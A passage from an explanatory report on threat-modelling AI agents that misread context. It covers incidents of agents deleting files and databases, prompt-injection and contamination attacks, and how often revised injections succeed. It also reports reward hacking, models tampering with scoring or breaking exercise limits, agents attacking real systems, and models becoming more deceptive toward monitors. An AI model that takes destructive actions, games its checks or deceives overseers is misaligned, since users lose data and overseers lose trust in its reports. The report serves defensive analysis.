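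Outsiders can also suffer losses. In the security exercises where Claude models attacked real systems, one model uploaded a malicious package that reached 15 systems, according to Open Magazine's *CLAUDE FOUND THE INTERNET*.

### Why nobody has a base rate

To calculate a base rate, we would divide the number of harmful misreadings by the number of occasions on which one could have happened, but we have neither number.

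User reports are a poor measure of how often agents misread context. People are more likely to post about losing 48,000 files than about losing one they restored from a backup, and they can't report an error they never noticed. They also often don't know what caused the damage. In *Cursor/Claude Code deleted my entire Documents folder on macOS*, a user who lost the folder's contents twice asks whether the agent or the operating system was to blame. Another developer accused Claude Code of repeatedly wiping uncommitted work, then found that a tool he had built was resetting the directory.

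Even when the agent did run the destructive command, it may not have misread the context. *Potential destructive command mis-parsing on Windows*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, describes a Codex agent that tried to delete a small temporary folder and apparently wiped the whole workspace. The user's best explanation is that the folder's name got lost as the command passed from one command-line program to another. If so, the agent had understood the situation correctly. A user replying in *Critical Data Loss Issue in Codex App for Windows* lost a folder outside the project after giving Codex full access and telling it to clean up "junk", and suspects the wording of the instruction. That looks more like a scope error, though it rests on the user's guess.

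Sometimes a single report gives two causes for the same incident. The headline of Tom's Hardware's *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev’s entire profile directory during routine backup* says that the agent mistook the user's home directory for a temporary backup, but also quotes the agent's explanation, "Sorry, typo". The first cause is a misreading, whereas a typo is a slip in carrying out a correct plan and would need a different fix.

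Collections of cases have the same problems. The security vendor Cyera has counted 188 cases, but its list is more useful for finding the original reports than for estimating how often such cases occur. Google DeepMind has reported that most of the flagged incidents in its coding-agent review were misunderstandings or overeagerness, but this does not show how common such incidents are.

The number of occasions is harder still for outsiders to find. The companies that run agents have the session logs, and Anthropic has published some results from real sessions, but users' reports come with no count of the sessions in which nothing went wrong. It also isn't obvious what to count. A long task may involve hundreds of actions, so an agent that errs once in a thousand actions could still spoil a large share of its tasks. If each of 200 actions independently had that chance of going wrong, the chance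 of at least one error would be

$$1 - (1 - 0.001)^{200} \approx 18\%$$

Real errors aren't independent, since one wrong belief can affect every later step. But the example shows why the same agent can look very different when its error rate is measured per action rather than per task.

OpenAI's test of Operator came closer to ordinary use than either benchmark, but it was small and is now old. A team that wants a number for its threat model will have to measure its own agent, with the tools, permissions and kinds of task it will have when deployed.

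## Do published frameworks have a place for misreading?

Many teams start their threat list from a published framework and tend to look for what it names. Most well-known frameworks include some wording that could cover a misreading that no attacker caused. Only Microsoft's taxonomy of agent failures gives misinterpretation its own entry.

### Microsoft's taxonomy

Microsoft's AI Red Team, which attacks the company's own AI systems to find their weaknesses, published *Taxonomy of Failure Mode in Agentic AI Systems* (Bryan, Severi and colleagues) in April 2025. The taxonomy lists 27 ways an agent can fail. It separates failures that only agents can have from "existing" ones that also affect other AI systems, and divides both groups into safety and security. Misinterpretation of instructions is one of the seven existing safety failures. It occurs when an agent with wide latitude misinterprets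 what the user intends and takes the wrong action. In the paper's example, a user discussing one record in a database table tells the agent to "get rid of it", and the agent deletes the whole table.

This agent misidentified what the user was referring to. A definition based on the user's intent fits that error well but is a poor fit for some others. For example, the agent that apparently mistook Windows junctions for ordinary folders may have interpreted the developer's request correctly. A team that takes the entry literally will consider unclear requests but may never ask whether the agent could misread the disk.

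Two other entries fill part of the gap with examples that involve no attacker. In the "excessive agency" entry, a manager asks for advice about an underperforming employee, and an agent with full access to the personnel system dismisses the employee. The agent treats a question as permission, which is a scope error. The entry on agents that put their objective before safety describes a database agent whose job is to add new records. When storage runs short, the agent misreads its goal and deletes all the old records to make room.

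Oddly, this taxonomy classes the dismissal as a security failure and the deleted table as a safety failure. Microsoft defines security failures as those that cause a loss of confidentiality, availability or integrity, and safety failures as those that affect the responsible use of AI, often by harming users or society. The deleted table is no longer available, so it seems to meet the security definition too. Because misinterpretation is listed under safety, a security team that reads only the security half of the taxonomy will miss it.

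Microsoft added seven failure modes in June 2026. In Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems*, the descriptions of six of them presuppose an attacker or a compromised component:

- Supply-chain compromise: a plugin or prompt template from outside carries instructions that change the agent's behaviour.
- Goal hijacking: an adversary's instructions look like part of the task and quietly redirect the agent.
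- Inter-agent trust escalation: a compromised agent claims an identity or permissions that it doesn't have.
- Visual attack: a screen or image contains instructions that people are unlikely to notice but the agent reads.
- Session context contamination: an adversary introduces data early in a session to bias later decisions.
- Plugin abuse: for example, a malicious server overrides the behaviour of trusted ones.

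The seventh is capability disclosure, in which an agent reveals details such as its tools or the rules that trigger human approval. A curious user can cause this just by asking, although Microsoft is mainly worried about how an attacker could use the answer.

Microsoft's update probably focuses on attackers because it draws on a year of exercises in which red teams attacked working agents. Such exercises show which attacks succeed, but they are a poor way to discover how agents misread honest requests. The seven modes extend the 2025 list, and Microsoft announced no removals, so the entry on misinterpretation presumably remains.

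A team can adapt two of the new entries by leaving out the adversary. A colleague's outdated note can bias a long session just as planted data can. An agent can also overstate its authority by mistake, for instance when it delegates a task that the user never requested. Microsoft tells teams to ask whether each category can occur in their system and under what conditions, which allows this kind of adaptation.

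### OWASP's two lists

OWASP is a non-profit foundation best known for its lists of common software security risks. Its guide *Agentic AI* (2025) covers 17 threats and describes most of them as attacks. The closest to misreading is T7, "misaligned and deceptive behaviours". In the summary table, OWASP says that agents may cause harm by "misinterpreting goals" and that this happens "without direct malicious input".

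Later in the guide, OWASP describes T7 again, this time as the result of attackers exploiting an agent. Most of its examples involve agents that get round a rule. A trading agent ignores regulations to meet its profit target, and another agent claims to have a vision impairment so that a person will solve a CAPTCHA for it. OWASP also distinguishes T7 from "random error or prompt failure". The email to the wrong Mike therefore fits T7 poorly, even under the description that doesn't require an attacker.

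The guide does give one example of an honest mistake, in its discussion of cascading hallucinations. One agent misinterprets an anomaly in a financial transaction as legitimate, and other agents then validate the error and act on it. But the corresponding entry, T5, is titled "Cascading Hallucination Attacks", and a team that reads only the list of threats would not see the example.

OWASP's other list, the *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025), describes ten risks, numbered ASI01 to ASI10, mostly through attacks. The best place for a misreading is ASI02, tool misuse. The threat guide's entry of the same name requires an attacker, but security vendors explain the Top 10's version more broadly. Galileo's *OWASP ASI02* lists ambiguous instructions as a cause, and Snyk's *Agentic tool misuse and exploitation* adds flawed planning and notes that the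 agent may stay within its permissions throughout. Adversa AI's *OWASP ASI02* divides the entry into exploitation, which an attacker drives, and unintentional misuse, such as an agent deleting the wrong folder. A team that uses OWASP's numbering can reasonably put the wrong Mike case here too.

ASI10 (rogue agents) is a less suitable place for misreading. Sotiropoulos and colleagues associate it with misalignment, concealment and self-directed action, and their example is the Replit agent that deleted a live database during a code freeze. Snyk's *Rogue agents* defines such agents as malicious or compromised, but the public evidence doesn't establish that the Replit agent was either. A team that accepted the label might look for a hidden goal when it needed to state the freeze more clearly. According to PointGuard AI's *OWASP ASI10*, the entry concerns how an agent behaves after it diverges,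 however the divergence began. The Replit case fits that reading even if the cause is unknown.

ASI08, cascading failures, also applies regardless of cause. Adversa AI's *Cascading Failures in Agentic AI* quotes OWASP's explanation that the entry covers how faults spread "rather than their origin". If an agent saved the supplier's address as the project contact, ASI08 would cover the later misdirected emails, but the team would still need another entry for the first one.

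### Broad terms and gaps

The Google paper that describes the wrong Mike has a category broad enough to include misreading. Its two main concerns are the disclosure of sensitive data and "rogue actions", which it defines as "unintended, harmful, or policy-violating actions". An agent that acts on a misreading will usually do something its user didn't intend, which meets this definition. But the category is too broad to help a team decide what to look for, and the word "rogue" may lead people to think of an agent with bad motives.

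MAESTRO is a framework from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, for examining agentic systems layer by layer. Its closest entry to misreading is the "goal misalignment cascade", in which one agent passes a mistaken goal to another. Josh Beck, a security architect at the software company SAS, gives the example of a coding agent whose goal becomes writing only video games, and which then gets a calendar agent to schedule gaming sessions for the user. Beck points out that this goal isn't malicious. The example is rather fanciful, but an agent could pass on a misunderstood scope in the same way. As Beck acknowledges, a cascade needs at least two agents, so the entry doesn't cover a single agent that emails the wrong person.

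STRIDE has no category for honest mistakes, and OWASP says that methods of STRIDE's generation need to be extended or mapped to AI vulnerabilities. MITRE ATLAS, which began in 2020 as the Adversarial ML Threat Matrix, has no natural place for honest mistakes either, because it catalogues techniques that attackers use against AI systems. The security company Trend Micro observed in 2024 that accidental risk often stems from a weakness rather than from an ATLAS technique or an OWASP vulnerability. ATLAS can still help a team with misreadings that an attacker causes.

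Microsoft and OWASP offer the most specific entries, and the table below matches them to the five things an agent can misread.

| What the agent misreads | Nearest entry in Microsoft's taxonomy | Nearest entry in OWASP's lists |
|---|---|---|
| Source of a text | Cross-domain prompt injection; the description covers any instruction found in data, but the example has an attacker | Goal hijack (ASI01), framed as an attack |
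| Scope or referent of an instruction | Misinterpretation of instructions; excessive agency | Tool misuse (ASI02), where the cause is an ambiguous instruction |
| State of the environment | None of its own; hallucinations comes closest | Tool misuse (ASI02), as when an agent deletes the wrong folder |
| Setting | None; "impact outside intended environment" appears as an effect of other failures | None |
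| Goal | Prioritisation leading to user safety issues | Misaligned and deceptive behaviours (T7) |

The lack of an entry for misreading the setting is a serious gap, because Claude models attacked real organisations while apparently treating them as part of an exercise. Microsoft recognises that an agent can affect things outside its intended environment without anyone meaning harm, but lists this as a consequence. A team has to work out for itself that an agent might cause it by mistaking a live system for a test.

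### Do accidents belong in a threat model?

Some people reserve the word "threat" for intelligent adversaries and would leave accidents to hazard analysis, which studies how a system can reach a dangerous state whether or not anyone intends it. This view appears more often in definitions than in full arguments. OWASP defines threat modelling as analysis "from an adversarial perspective", though its T7 partly departs from that. Entrepreneur's *Your AI Agents Can Go Rogue Without You Knowing* similarly separates AI safety, which deals with flaws in a model's design, from AI security, which deals with malicious outsiders.

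Trend Micro comes closer to giving a reason. It sorts rogue AI into malicious, accidental and subverted kinds, and argues that telling them apart helps with mitigation because their causes differ. Attackers deploy the malicious kind to use other people's computers. The accidental kind comes from human error or the limits of the technology, so better configuration and testing may prevent it.

Defences against chance can indeed fail against intent. Suppose a system has two checks and each misses one harmful action in 100. If the misses are independent, the chance that an accidental action gets past both is

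$$0.01 \times 0.01 = 0.0001$$

or one in 10,000. That figure offers little comfort against an attacker, who can keep trying until something passes both checks and then use it repeatedly. An attacker will also look for a way round each new defence, whereas an accident won't.

This is a good argument for analysing disk failures separately from burglars. It is weaker for misreadings, which aren't much like random faults. An ambiguous request can mislead both the agent and the second model meant to check it, as when Anthropic's classifier took "clean up the PR" as consent to overwrite shared history. The two checks then tend to fail together, so an estimate of one in 10,000 is far too optimistic even without an attacker.

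Other practitioners are willing to put accidents and attacks in the same threat model. In Shostack + Friends' *Google's approach to AI Agents*, Adam Shostack reads Google's paper as a high-level threat model and recommends it as a template that other teams can fill in with more specific threats. The paper's main concerns include unintended actions, and Shostack doesn't object to this, though he doesn't discuss whether accidents belong in a threat model.

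Shostack does object to the way Google uses "alignment", which in this paper means that an agent's actions reasonably match what the user intends. He asks whose interests count if the travel company Expedia uses Google's Gemini to sell him a ticket. He also quotes a Google DeepMind definition of misalignment in which the system "knowingly causes harm against the intent of the developer". An honest mistake is misalignment if the test is the user's intent, but not if the system has to know that it is causing harm. A team that writes "misaligned action" in its threat model should therefore say which definition it means.

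Beck argues for inclusion more directly. He wants every threat model for agentic AI to show goals and instructions, just as it shows trust boundaries and data flows. His diagrams use a "goal boundary" to mark a point where agents exchange goals and somebody should validate them. They also distinguish tools that send the model instructions from tools that only accept parameters. He is mainly concerned with attackers there, but a carelessly written tool description could also mislead an agent.

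Including misreading in a threat model is also practical because the same controls often work against misreading and attacks. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, counts accidental harm among the risks of agent security. Its *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* concentrates on attacks but suggests that the same layers of defence may also help prevent accidents. For example, a user who has to confirm an irreversible action can catch an error whether it came from flawed reasoning, a misunderstood instruction or prompt injection. Microsoft's 2026 update similarly recommends stricter approval for actions that are harder to undo or could do wider damage. The assets are also the same, since a company that loses its customer table needs to recover it whether the cause was an attack or a misreading.

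Logs may not reveal whether an incident was an accident or an attack. Suppose a log shows that an agent read a shared document and then emailed a file to an outside address. A colleague's careless note and an attacker's planted instruction would produce much the same log entries. Bryan and colleagues warn that information about where data came from can disappear as agents pass it along, so investigators may not be able to find out who wrote the text. If the company keeps accidents and attacks in separate documents, somebody has to choose which one the incident belongs in before anyone knows what happened.

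These are good reasons to list misreadings alongside attacks, but a team should estimate the likelihood of each differently. It can measure how often an agent misreads ordinary requests, whereas the likelihood of an attack depends on who might want to carry one out and what they can do. The Frontier Model Forum says the field still lacks standard tests of how reliably agents handle sensitive tasks when nobody is attacking them.

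A separate hazard analysis can work well in organisations that already do one, such as makers of medical devices, provided the hazard analysts and the security team share their findings. Many software teams don't do hazard analysis, so if they exclude misreadings from the threat model, probably nobody will analyse them.

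## When does an attacker cause the misreading?

An attacker can cause a misreading by controlling something the agent reads, such as an email or a web page. The agent may make an error it could also have made by accident, but the attacker chose the text for its effect, so a team can learn much less about the danger from a low error rate in ordinary use.

Prompt injection, the most familiar case, makes the agent misread a source. In David C's example, a recruiter's system asks a model whether each CV meets the job's requirements. One candidate's CV contains hidden text telling the model to approve it, and the model treats the text as an instruction. The candidate doesn't need access to the system to do this. As Díaz and colleagues point out, an agent that makes this mistake carries out the attacker's command with the user's authority.

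Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Guides the Agent?*, call such an agent "honest but vulnerable". Their detector looks for the passage that guided a tool call, identifies who supplied it, and checks whether that provider had enough authority for the action. In their tests, it caught 93.4% of unauthorised calls and wrongly flagged 6.7% of authorised ones. They label every call that fails the check malicious, which is too strong, because a call prompted by a colleague's innocent reminder could also fail. The check could therefore work against accidents as well as attacks.

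### The confused deputy

Security engineers knew a version of this problem long before language models. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes an incident about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare had a compiler (a program that translates code into a form the computer can run) that kept usage statistics in its own directory, so the engineers gave it permission to write there. The company's billing file was in the same directory. A user ran the compiler and named the billing file as the destination for some optional output. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the compiler overwrote the billing records.

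The compiler had its own authority and the user's, and no way to indicate which one it was using. Hardy doesn't say whether the user meant any harm, and his diagnosis doesn't depend on it. His solution was a capability, a reference that identifies a file and carries permission to use it. The user would have to supply a capability for the output file, so the compiler could no longer apply its own permission to the user's request by mistake.

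An agent is in a similar position when it reads a stranger's email while holding its user's permissions. The compiler wrote statistics and output in separate steps, so engineers could give each step the right authority. A language model has no such separation. David C therefore calls it an "inherently confusable deputy" and argues that developers can reduce the risk and the impact but can't remove the flaw. He recommends a rule from an online discussion that when a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. A stranger's email then can't make the agent do anything the stranger couldn't do directly, whether or not the stranger is hostile.

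*A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (Siu, He and colleagues, 2026) uses "confused deputy" more narrowly, to mean an agent that uses its own permissions to give a genuine, logged-in user something that user has no right to, such as everyone's salaries. The agent knows who is asking but misjudges what that person is allowed to have. The request could be innocent, since an employee may not know that salaries are confidential.

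### Contamination over a long session

An attacker can cause a misreading without giving the agent a command, by planting data early in a session that biases the agent's later reasoning. This is called session context contamination. Microsoft's red team found it very effective, and hard to detect because neither the data nor any later step looks clearly wrong by itself. To detect it, a defender has to examine behaviour across the whole session, which most of the systems the team attacked couldn't do.

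Ordinary users can also contaminate an agent's context. *No Attacker Needed* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) showed this with agents that share memory or conversation history between users. In one example, a user of a hospital database asks how many patients there were last year and explains that "last year" means the past 12 months. The agent stores the explanation. When another user asks about last year, meaning the calendar year, the agent gives the wrong number with no sign of an error.

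The researchers wrote harmless conventions like this one and paired each with up to three related tasks that the agent could do correctly without it. The stored convention changed the result in 57–71% of runs, depending on the dataset. Those rates are high partly because the researchers chose tasks related to the conventions, and all the agents ran on GPT-4o, a 2024 model. Still, the results show that an agent can misapply one person's legitimate instruction to someone else. Checking that the convention's author was an authorised user would not have caught the error.

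### One action, four tests

Whether an action is a violation often depends on facts outside the action itself. Siu and colleagues define an agent's execution context as the user's prompt, the history of actions and results, the agent's memory, the state of the environment, the list of authenticated sources and the permissions between sources. They then set four conditions for a secure action:

- Task alignment: the user's objective is one the agent may pursue, and its work as a whole still serves that objective.
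- Action alignment: this particular action serves the objective.
- Source authorisation: the instructions behind the action came from authenticated sources.
- Data isolation: everyone who receives information has permission to receive it.

Suppose an agent sends a project budget to a supplier. The supplier is allowed to see the budget in every row of the table except the last.

| Who asked, and why | Verdict | What fails |
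|---|---|---|
| The user asks the agent to send the budget to the supplier | Legitimate | Nothing |
| The user wants a stranger's email summarised, and the email tells the agent to send the budget | Violation | Source authorisation and action alignment |
| The user wants a summary of the budget, and the agent also sends the file because it thinks the supplier would find it useful | Violation | Action alignment |
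| The user wants prices compared, and the agent starts negotiating and sends the budget as part of that | Violation | Task alignment and action alignment |
| The user asks the agent to send the budget, which contains another client's confidential figures | Violation | Data isolation |

The supplier receives a budget in all five cases, so most of them would be hard to tell apart with a filter that checks only the outgoing message.

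None of the last three rows involves an attacker. Siu and colleagues write mainly about attacks, but several of their examples don't need an attacker either. A cooking assistant violates task alignment when, told to order ingredients, it also buys a frying pan because the recipe recommends one. It violates action alignment when, asked to suggest recipes, it looks up the user's medical records, and data isolation when it mentions one user's grocery budget to another. Source authorisation can also fail without an attacker, as when an agent obeys a reminder in a colleague's meeting notes. The email to the wrong Mike violates action alignment because it doesn't do what the user wanted, and it also violates data isolation if the supplier had no right to the contents.

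The formal version of the framework has a flaw that matters for anyone who wants to turn it into a checklist. If *T*, *A*, *S* and *D* stand for the four conditions in the order above, Siu and colleagues define a secure action as

$$\text{secure} \iff T \land A \land (S \lor A) \land D$$

The formula includes the "or" because users sometimes want an agent to follow outside text. A recipe from an unknown website may tell the agent to set the oven to a certain temperature, which is fine if it serves the meal. But the formula already requires *A*, so the third bracket is always true when the second condition holds, and the source check never changes the result. In one of the paper's examples, a recipe page tells the agent which of the user's payment cards to use. Paying with that card serves the order, so the formula would allow it, but the researchers call it a violation.

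The example seems right, but the formula seems too permissive. Outside text can reasonably supply details of a task, but it shouldn't determine which of the user's cards, accounts or credentials are used. A team that adopts the four conditions should therefore keep the question about sources separate.

The conditions can also miss an agent that misreads the state of its environment. The test for action alignment uses the action, the history and the objective, but not the environment. The clean-up that followed Windows junctions into a developer's live files might well have passed that test, because clearing the test environment was part of the job and the history may not have shown where the junctions led. Siu and colleagues focus on confidentiality and integrity and leave availability aside, and they don't claim their four conditions are complete.

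### An average against a search

Let *r(x)* be the chance that an agent goes wrong on an input *x*, and *P(x)* the share of ordinary work in which that input turns up. Accidents then happen at the average rate

$$\bar{r} = \sum_x P(x)\, r(x)$$

A team can estimate this average by testing the agent on a representative sample of its normal work. If the average is low, accidents should be rare as long as the work and the agent stay much the same. An attacker will instead look for the input with the largest *r(x)* and reuse it, however rarely it would occur by chance.

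Prompt injections can succeed far more often when an attacker revises them in response to the agent's behaviour. In *BrowseSafe++*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested browser agents built on seven models with 1,024 tasks, using injections that mostly came from real websites. The unmodified injections succeeded on 0.49–4.00% of tasks. When the researchers could revise them, with up to 64 attempts per task, they succeeded on 30.66–95.41%.

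Extra attempts alone don't explain this. For the agent running on Kimi K2, the original rate was 0.59%. Independent attempts at that rate would have succeeded at least once on no more than about 32% of tasks:

$$1 - (1 - 0.0059)^{64} \approx 32\%$$

The actual figure was 95.41%. The success rate of fixed injections was also a poor guide to which agent would best resist revised ones. Fixed injections succeeded least often against GPT-5.5, at 0.49%, but revised ones succeeded on 65.23% of its tasks. For Claude Sonnet 5, the rate rose from 2.05% with fixed injections to 30.66% with revised ones, the lowest final rate of the seven agents. Revised injections succeeded against Sonnet 5 on 7.90% of tasks where the attacker needed it to change something, such as a file or a setting, and on 40.57% where the attacker only needed a wrong answer.

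Anthropic found a smaller gap of the same kind in July 2026, when it tested Claude Opus 5 in coding environments without extra safeguards. Only 0.56% of attacks succeeded, but in 13 of the 40 scenarios at least one of 200 attempts did. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, that number would have been about 27. The successes were therefore concentrated in a minority of scenarios, which would suit an attacker.

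These tests give the attacker advantages that are uncommon in practice. Anthropic notes that real attackers usually don't know the details of the system they target, and that repeated attempts make detection more likely. But an attacker can plant one text on a public page and wait for many agents to read it. If the text works once in 500 readings, it will mislead about 20 of the first 10,000 agents, and the attacker doesn't need to know who they belong to.

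### None of 720

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a test in which none of 720 prompt-injection attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode, where a classifier checks the agent's actions. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test coding agents, in the versions available on 17 July 2026, against 72 scenarios that Anthropic hadn't seen. Each scenario ran ten times. Attacks on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, running in Codex with its own automatic review, succeeded 5.83% of the time. That corresponds to 42 out of 720, so the 720 attempts appear to be per model.

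Zero successes don't imply a zero rate. If the true success rate were *p* and the attempts were independent, the chance of seeing no successes would be (1 − *p*)^720. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^{720} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{720} \approx 0.4\%$$

So for any one of the models, the result is compatible with a success rate of up to about one in 240.

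Even that bound is too low, because ten runs of one scenario provide less information than runs of ten different scenarios. If all ten runs of a scenario always turned out the same way, the test would amount to 72 independent observations and the bound would rise to about 4%. The correct bound is probably between the two. The clustering in Anthropic's coding test suggests that results depend heavily on the choice of scenario.

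The larger problem is that the attacks were optimised against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, and nobody adapted them to the models tested, so the result shows that those attacks didn't carry over to the newer models. A bound of 0.4%, or even 4%, applies to more attacks of the same kind, not to an attacker who studies the current product and keeps trying. Anthropic warned in July that fixed sets of known attacks can give a false sense of security.

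The test also provides little evidence about how much auto mode contributed, because attacks on Anthropic's latest models rarely succeeded even with the safeguards off. Their average success rate was 0.09%, which comes to two successes in 2,160 attempts if that average covers the same three models.

A team cannot tell from any of this how often an agent will obey an innocent note by mistake. An ordinary note is probably less persuasive than text optimised to mislead a model, but it looks less suspicious, and a filter that searches for malicious instructions may let it through.

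Willison, who treats accidental damage and prompt injection as separate problems and worries more about the second, asked for more independent confirmation of the result. Less than three weeks later, Willison (2026) reported that the security researcher Johann Rehberger had found an attack on Claude Code with Opus 5 in auto mode that, by Rehberger's account, worked about 80% of the time. A reader pointed out that this wasn't prompt injection in the usual sense, because the model never obeyed an instruction planted by the attacker. Willison agreed and called it a "confused environment attack". The agent had misread the state of its environment, an error that the 720 attempts weren't designed to test for.

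## What do specification gaming and goal misgeneralisation add?

An agent can pursue the wrong goal even when the user's request is clear and no attacker has tampered with anything it reads. The error may come from its training. Developers train agents partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and a grader, usually a program, gives each attempt a score, called the reward. Training then makes high-scoring behaviour more likely.

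In specification gaming, the reward measures the wrong thing, and the model learns to satisfy the measure in a way that defeats its purpose. This is also called reward hacking when the measure is a training reward, though many people now use that term for any cheating on a task. In goal misgeneralisation, the reward is right, but several goals would have earned it equally well during training, and the model learns one that nobody intended.

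### More closed tickets, fewer solved problems

Suppose a company wants a support agent to solve customers' problems (the intended objective) but judges it by how many tickets it closes (the proxy). The agent has eight hours of computing time a day and a long queue. A careful answer takes 12 minutes and solves the problem 90% of the time, while a stock reply takes two minutes and solves it 10% of the time. The agent closes the ticket after either reply.

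| Hours on careful answers | Hours on stock replies | Tickets closed | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0 | 40 | 36 |
| 4 | 4 | 140 | 30 |
| 0 | 8 | 240 | 24 |

For every hour the agent shifts to sending stock replies, it closes 25 more tickets and solves 1.5 fewer problems. If it maximises closures, it closes six times as many tickets and solves a third fewer problems.

*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) restates a formal version of this idea from 2022. Let a policy, π, be a way of behaving, and let $\hat{R}$ and $R^*$ be its average scores on the proxy and on the intended objective. The proxy is "hackable" if there are two policies for which

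$$\hat{R}(\pi_1) > \hat{R}(\pi_2) \quad\text{and}\quad R^*(\pi_1) < R^*(\pi_2)$$

Here π₁ sends only stock replies and π₂ sends only careful answers. The result depends on the share of problems that stock replies solve, which the company may never have measured. If that share were above 15%, stock replies would solve more problems per hour than careful answers, and the agent with the most closures would also help the most customers.

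Most everyday measures are probably hackable in this sense, because the definition only requires that a worse policy with a better score exists. An agent still has to find such a policy, and early systems did so more or less by accident. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, mentions a boat that circled to collect power-ups instead of finishing its race, and a robot claw that hovered in front of a ball, which made the person judging it think it had grabbed the ball. Feedback on a language model's answers can have the same weakness, since it may reward the appearance of correctness instead of a finished task (*Trustworthy Agentic AI*, 2026).

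### Passing the tests without working software

Coding agents have an obvious proxy, because developers often judge the code by whether it passes automated tests. Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, gave agents 30 programming tasks, ranging from a small program that reads structured text to the core of an operating system. Each agent received a written specification and a set of visible tests that checked features one at a time. The researchers held back other tests that combined those features as a real user would. For a database, a visible test might join two tables, while a hidden one joined them, grouped the rows and filtered the groups in a single query. The specification required everything in the hidden tests. The researchers then compared the two pass rates:

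$$\Delta = s_{\text{visible}} - s_{\text{hidden}}$$

The agents passed nearly all the visible tests, but many of their programs failed the hidden ones. For Claude Code, the average gap between the visible and hidden pass rates was roughly 43–48 percentage points, depending on how the researchers organised its repeated attempts. The worst gap was 21 points on tasks of under 10,000 lines of code and 100 points on tasks of over 25,000. One program that was meant to be a compiler was a 2,900-line lookup table of memorised test inputs.

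A gap can come from lack of skill as well as from gaming, though Zhao and colleagues treat any gap as gaming. An agent that honestly tries to build a database but can't make its parts work together leaves the same kind of gap as one that cheats. The weaker models also had larger gaps, as one would expect if lack of skill explained part of the result. The gap is still useful to a team because it shows how far a clean test report overstates the quality of the code.

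Some agents tamper with how their work is scored. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, asked OpenAI's o3 to write a fast routine for a graphics chip. According to METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), the model's program found the answer that the scoring system had already calculated, returned it, and stopped the system from measuring the real running time. METR found reward hacking by an earlier version of o3 in 0.7% of runs on one collection of tasks, but in every run of one task from another collection. METR suspects hacking was more common in the second collection partly because the model could see the whole scoring function.

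Newer models do this too. In a 2026 METR report quoted in 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report*, Claude Opus 4.6 tried to reward hack in about 80% of its attempts at one hard programming task. The UK AI Security Institute set models cybersecurity exercises with explicit limits, and its *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model it checked tried to break those limits at least some of the time. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* puts the rate for GPT-5.4 at 14.1%.

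Researchers disagree about the cause of reward hacking. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) describes it as a structural consequence of having capable models optimise proxies, rather than an artefact of particular training choices. AISI found no clear trend with capability and thinks the details of training matter a great deal. These views are compatible if proxies always create an incentive for reward hacking and training affects how often models do it.

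Most of this evidence comes from tests, many chosen for their difficulty. For ordinary use, Rogero cites the research group Transluce, which reviewed real coding sessions for agents that lied about their success or weakened the checks on their work. Transluce rated nearly 2% of the sessions severe. The harm can also reach outsiders. In July 2026, OpenAI models attacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and benchmarks, apparently to cheat on tests they had been set.

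Reward hacking may also make other kinds of misconduct more likely. According to Rogero, Anthropic found in November 2025 that models which had learned to reward hack became much more likely to deceive, disrupt monitors and sabotage safety research. Further training on human feedback removed this behaviour from casual chats but not from more complex tasks. A team that tests such a model only in conversation could therefore miss what it does as an agent.

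### The coin at the end of the level

The classic example of goal misgeneralisation comes from CoinRun, a simple video game in which the player starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent for 200 million steps on 100,000 levels generated by a program. The agent earned 10 points for reaching the coin and nothing for anything else, as the researchers intended. But in every training level the coin was at the right-hand end, next to a wall, so "get the coin" and "go right" always earned the same reward.

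When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level. It was still skilled at dodging enemies and clearing obstacles. The researchers then made the end wall permeable to see whether the agent was heading for the wall or just going right. It ran through the wall all 114 times it got there. The part of the system that estimates how promising a position is had learned a different substitute for the coin from the part that chooses actions. It gave the highest value to positions beside the wall, with no noticeable difference when a coin was there.

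Langosco and colleagues define goal misgeneralisation as a case where an agent earns little reward in a changed environment because it still acts capably but appears to be optimising a different reward. To exclude agents that merely flounder, they compare two explanations of the agent's recorded behaviour, τ. A policy misgeneralises its goal if its reward is low and, on average,

$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) > p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)$$

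The left side is the probability that a system pursuing some goal would behave that way, and the right side is the probability that a system with fixed reactions and no goal would. The researchers acknowledge that this calculation quickly becomes impractical for large systems.

*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) uses a looser definition that applies to any learning system. The model must be capable of the intended task in the new situation, but its behaviour there must fit some other goal. The model doesn't have to represent that goal internally or want anything.

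An agent's score on the original reward helps to distinguish goal misgeneralisation from specification gaming. The CoinRun agent scores nothing when it misses the coin, whereas the support agent with the stock replies closes a record number of tickets. A team that keeps measuring an agent's performance in use can therefore notice a misgeneralised goal if its measure is sound, but the same measure won't reveal that the agent is gaming it.

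### The same error in language models

The CoinRun agent was a small network that played from images, but language models can make similar errors. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, ten worked examples of arithmetic expressions, each with two unknown values. The model was supposed to ask for the unknowns and then calculate the answer. When given "6 + 2", which has no unknowns, it asked "What's 6?" The prompt had told it to give the answer once it knew all the values, but every example included at least one question before the answer. A team can cause this error without training a model, by writing prompt examples that are too alike.

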